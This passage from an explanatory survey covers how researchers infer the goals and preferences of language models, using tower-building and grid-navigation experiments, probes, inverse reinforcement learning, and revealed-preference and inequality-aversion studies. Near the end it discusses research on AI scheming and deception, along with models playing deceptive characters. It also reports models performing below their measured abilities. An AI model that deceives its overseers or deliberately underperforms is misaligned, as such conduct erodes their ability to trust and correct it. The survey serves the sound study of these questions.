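In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10%. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately the model could estimate one block's height, and simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. Suppose towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 16.8 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is then $(16.2 - 15)/(16.8 - 15) = 1.2/1.8$, or about 0.67.

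Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. A system prompt that urged Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

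The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. If the order had changed at random from task to task, that would have been evidence against treating goal-directedness as a lasting property of a model. A score above 1 would have shown that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

This method supplies part of what Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacked, because it measures skill separately from the goal. But it takes the goal from the prompt and doesn't test for any others. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early gets the same score whether it is only weakly pursuing a tall tower or is also trying to keep the conversation short.

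### Rotated grids and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B the goal of reaching a marked square in a grid, which is a goal about world states. They then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and goal. None of these changes makes the route harder. If the model had preferred moving right, as the CoinRun agent seemed to, it should have done worse on some versions. They found no significant difference in any of their measures, which is evidence against a strong preference of this kind, though they could have missed a weak one.

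When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key it needed and reached the goal in every run. The useless key mentioned earlier, which it picked up in 17% of runs, was in grids without the door. Of the model's non-optimal moves, 75% went toward that key, but a fair share of random mistakes would too, because in an open grid up to two of the four possible moves bring the model closer to any given square.

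A third kind of grid had two equally short paths, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it associates keys with progress in games. They could test this by replacing the key with an object that has no such associations. If the model ignored that object, it would be picking up keys because of what they usually mean, not because it tends to collect objects.

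Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read a map of the grid from the model's activations. A probe with one hidden layer identified about 75% of squares correctly before the model reasoned about a move, but 60% afterward. Another probe predicted the model's coming moves. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. But for five or more moves ahead, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions. They think reasoning shifts the model's attention from the layout of the grid to the next step.

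The decoded maps explain many of the model's wrong moves, as described earlier under goal-directedness measures. Overall, though, the model's moves were optimal more often on the true grid than on the decoded one. If the decoded maps accurately recorded what the model believed, they should have predicted its moves better than the true grid did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this result to the probe, which picks a single square for the goal when the model's own representation is blurred. Allowing several candidate squares raised the share of optimal moves above that for the true grid. But some of this increase is automatic, since a move is more likely to count as optimal when there are more possible goals.

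Changing the activations had an effect only when the researchers changed all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. So the probes show that the activations contain information about the goal's location, but there is only weak evidence that the model uses the information the probes decode.

### Inferring a reward from text

Inverse reinforcement learning has a special difficulty with language models, because an unrestricted reward on states fits every possible model. If the state is the text so far and each action adds a word, then a state never recurs, and only one earlier text leads to it. An observer can therefore choose values for the possible next texts that reproduce the model's word probabilities exactly, and repeat this for every text that follows. In the two-room office, by contrast, a reward on rooms could fail to fit the behavior.

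Researchers therefore have to restrict the reward before they start. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to a model trained to avoid toxic language. The method keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards, which narrows as more rounds of evidence come in, and flags unfamiliar prompts on which the inferred reward is unreliable. This is a sensible way to treat ambiguity among the rewards considered, but the distribution can narrow around a wrong answer if the right one was never among them. Also, a preference about the world outside the text could only show up as a preference about what the text says.

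Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using decisions with a few possible outcomes. They ask a model how likely each outcome is and what it would decide, then work out how bad each kind of mistake would have to be to best explain its decisions. For example, if a model recommends treatment whenever it puts the chance of disease above 20%, it acts as if missing a case were four times as bad as a false alarm. The method reduces the ambiguity between beliefs and goals by assuming that the model believes the probabilities it states. If it actually believed 40% whenever it said 20%, the ratio would be only 1.5. No such weighting of mistakes would fit well if the model didn't become more likely to recommend treatment as its stated probability of disease rose.

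Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) narrowed the domain to two payoffs. Their models divided money between themselves and someone else, and the researchers fitted a standard formula for dislike of inequality. When the chooser is ahead, the formula is

$$U = x - \beta(x - y),$$

where $x$ is the chooser's payoff and $y$ the other person's. With 100 to divide, each extra unit that the chooser keeps changes $U$ by $1 - 2\beta$, so a chooser with $\beta$ above one-half splits the money equally. Most models did, and their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than that of people in similar experiments. But the models' choices changed when Cook and colleagues hid the social context. The payoffs were the same, so a utility function on payoffs alone can't explain the change. A description of the options has to include the setting as well, as it did for Sen's polite guest.

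*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers preferences from strategic games and checks them against answers to standard economic choice tasks. It represents every option in those tasks as three numbers in the same utility function, and its behavioral model allows for noisy optimization and occasional random choices. Comparing the two sources of evidence could show that the attribution is wrong, because one set of preferences has to fit behavior in two quite different situations.

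### Desires, characters and apes

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) ask what ChatGPT wants using *interpretationism*, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behavior. The system doesn't need a component labeled "desire" in its network, any more than a person needs one in the brain. This makes it easier for a language model to have desires, but attributing a desire to it is still justified only if that helps explain what it does. The claim that GPT-OSS-20B wants to reach the marked square explains its behavior well, since it predicts the model's moves on grids that the researchers have rotated. By contrast, the claim that these models want lives saved did badly in Zhou and Ackerman's competition.

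Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) urge caution in *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compares research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the earlier researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. The psychologist Herbert Terrace first thought that the chimpanzee Nim was forming sentences in sign language, but after studying films of the sessions he concluded that Nim was largely copying signs the teachers had just made. A prompt that asks which state of the world a model prefers may cue the model in a similar way, because it suggests both that the model has a preference and what the preference is about.

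Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly skeptical. An interpretationist can welcome this test because the two explanations predict different behavior.

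Another problem is that language models readily play characters. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character has any intention to deceive. The same uncertainty applies to utilities. Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer their questions as various American politicians. Its utilities when playing Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce very different rankings depending on the character it plays. The ranking it gives without such an instruction may belong to the assistant character its developers trained it to play. If so, that ranking might not predict what the model does when a prompt gives it another role.
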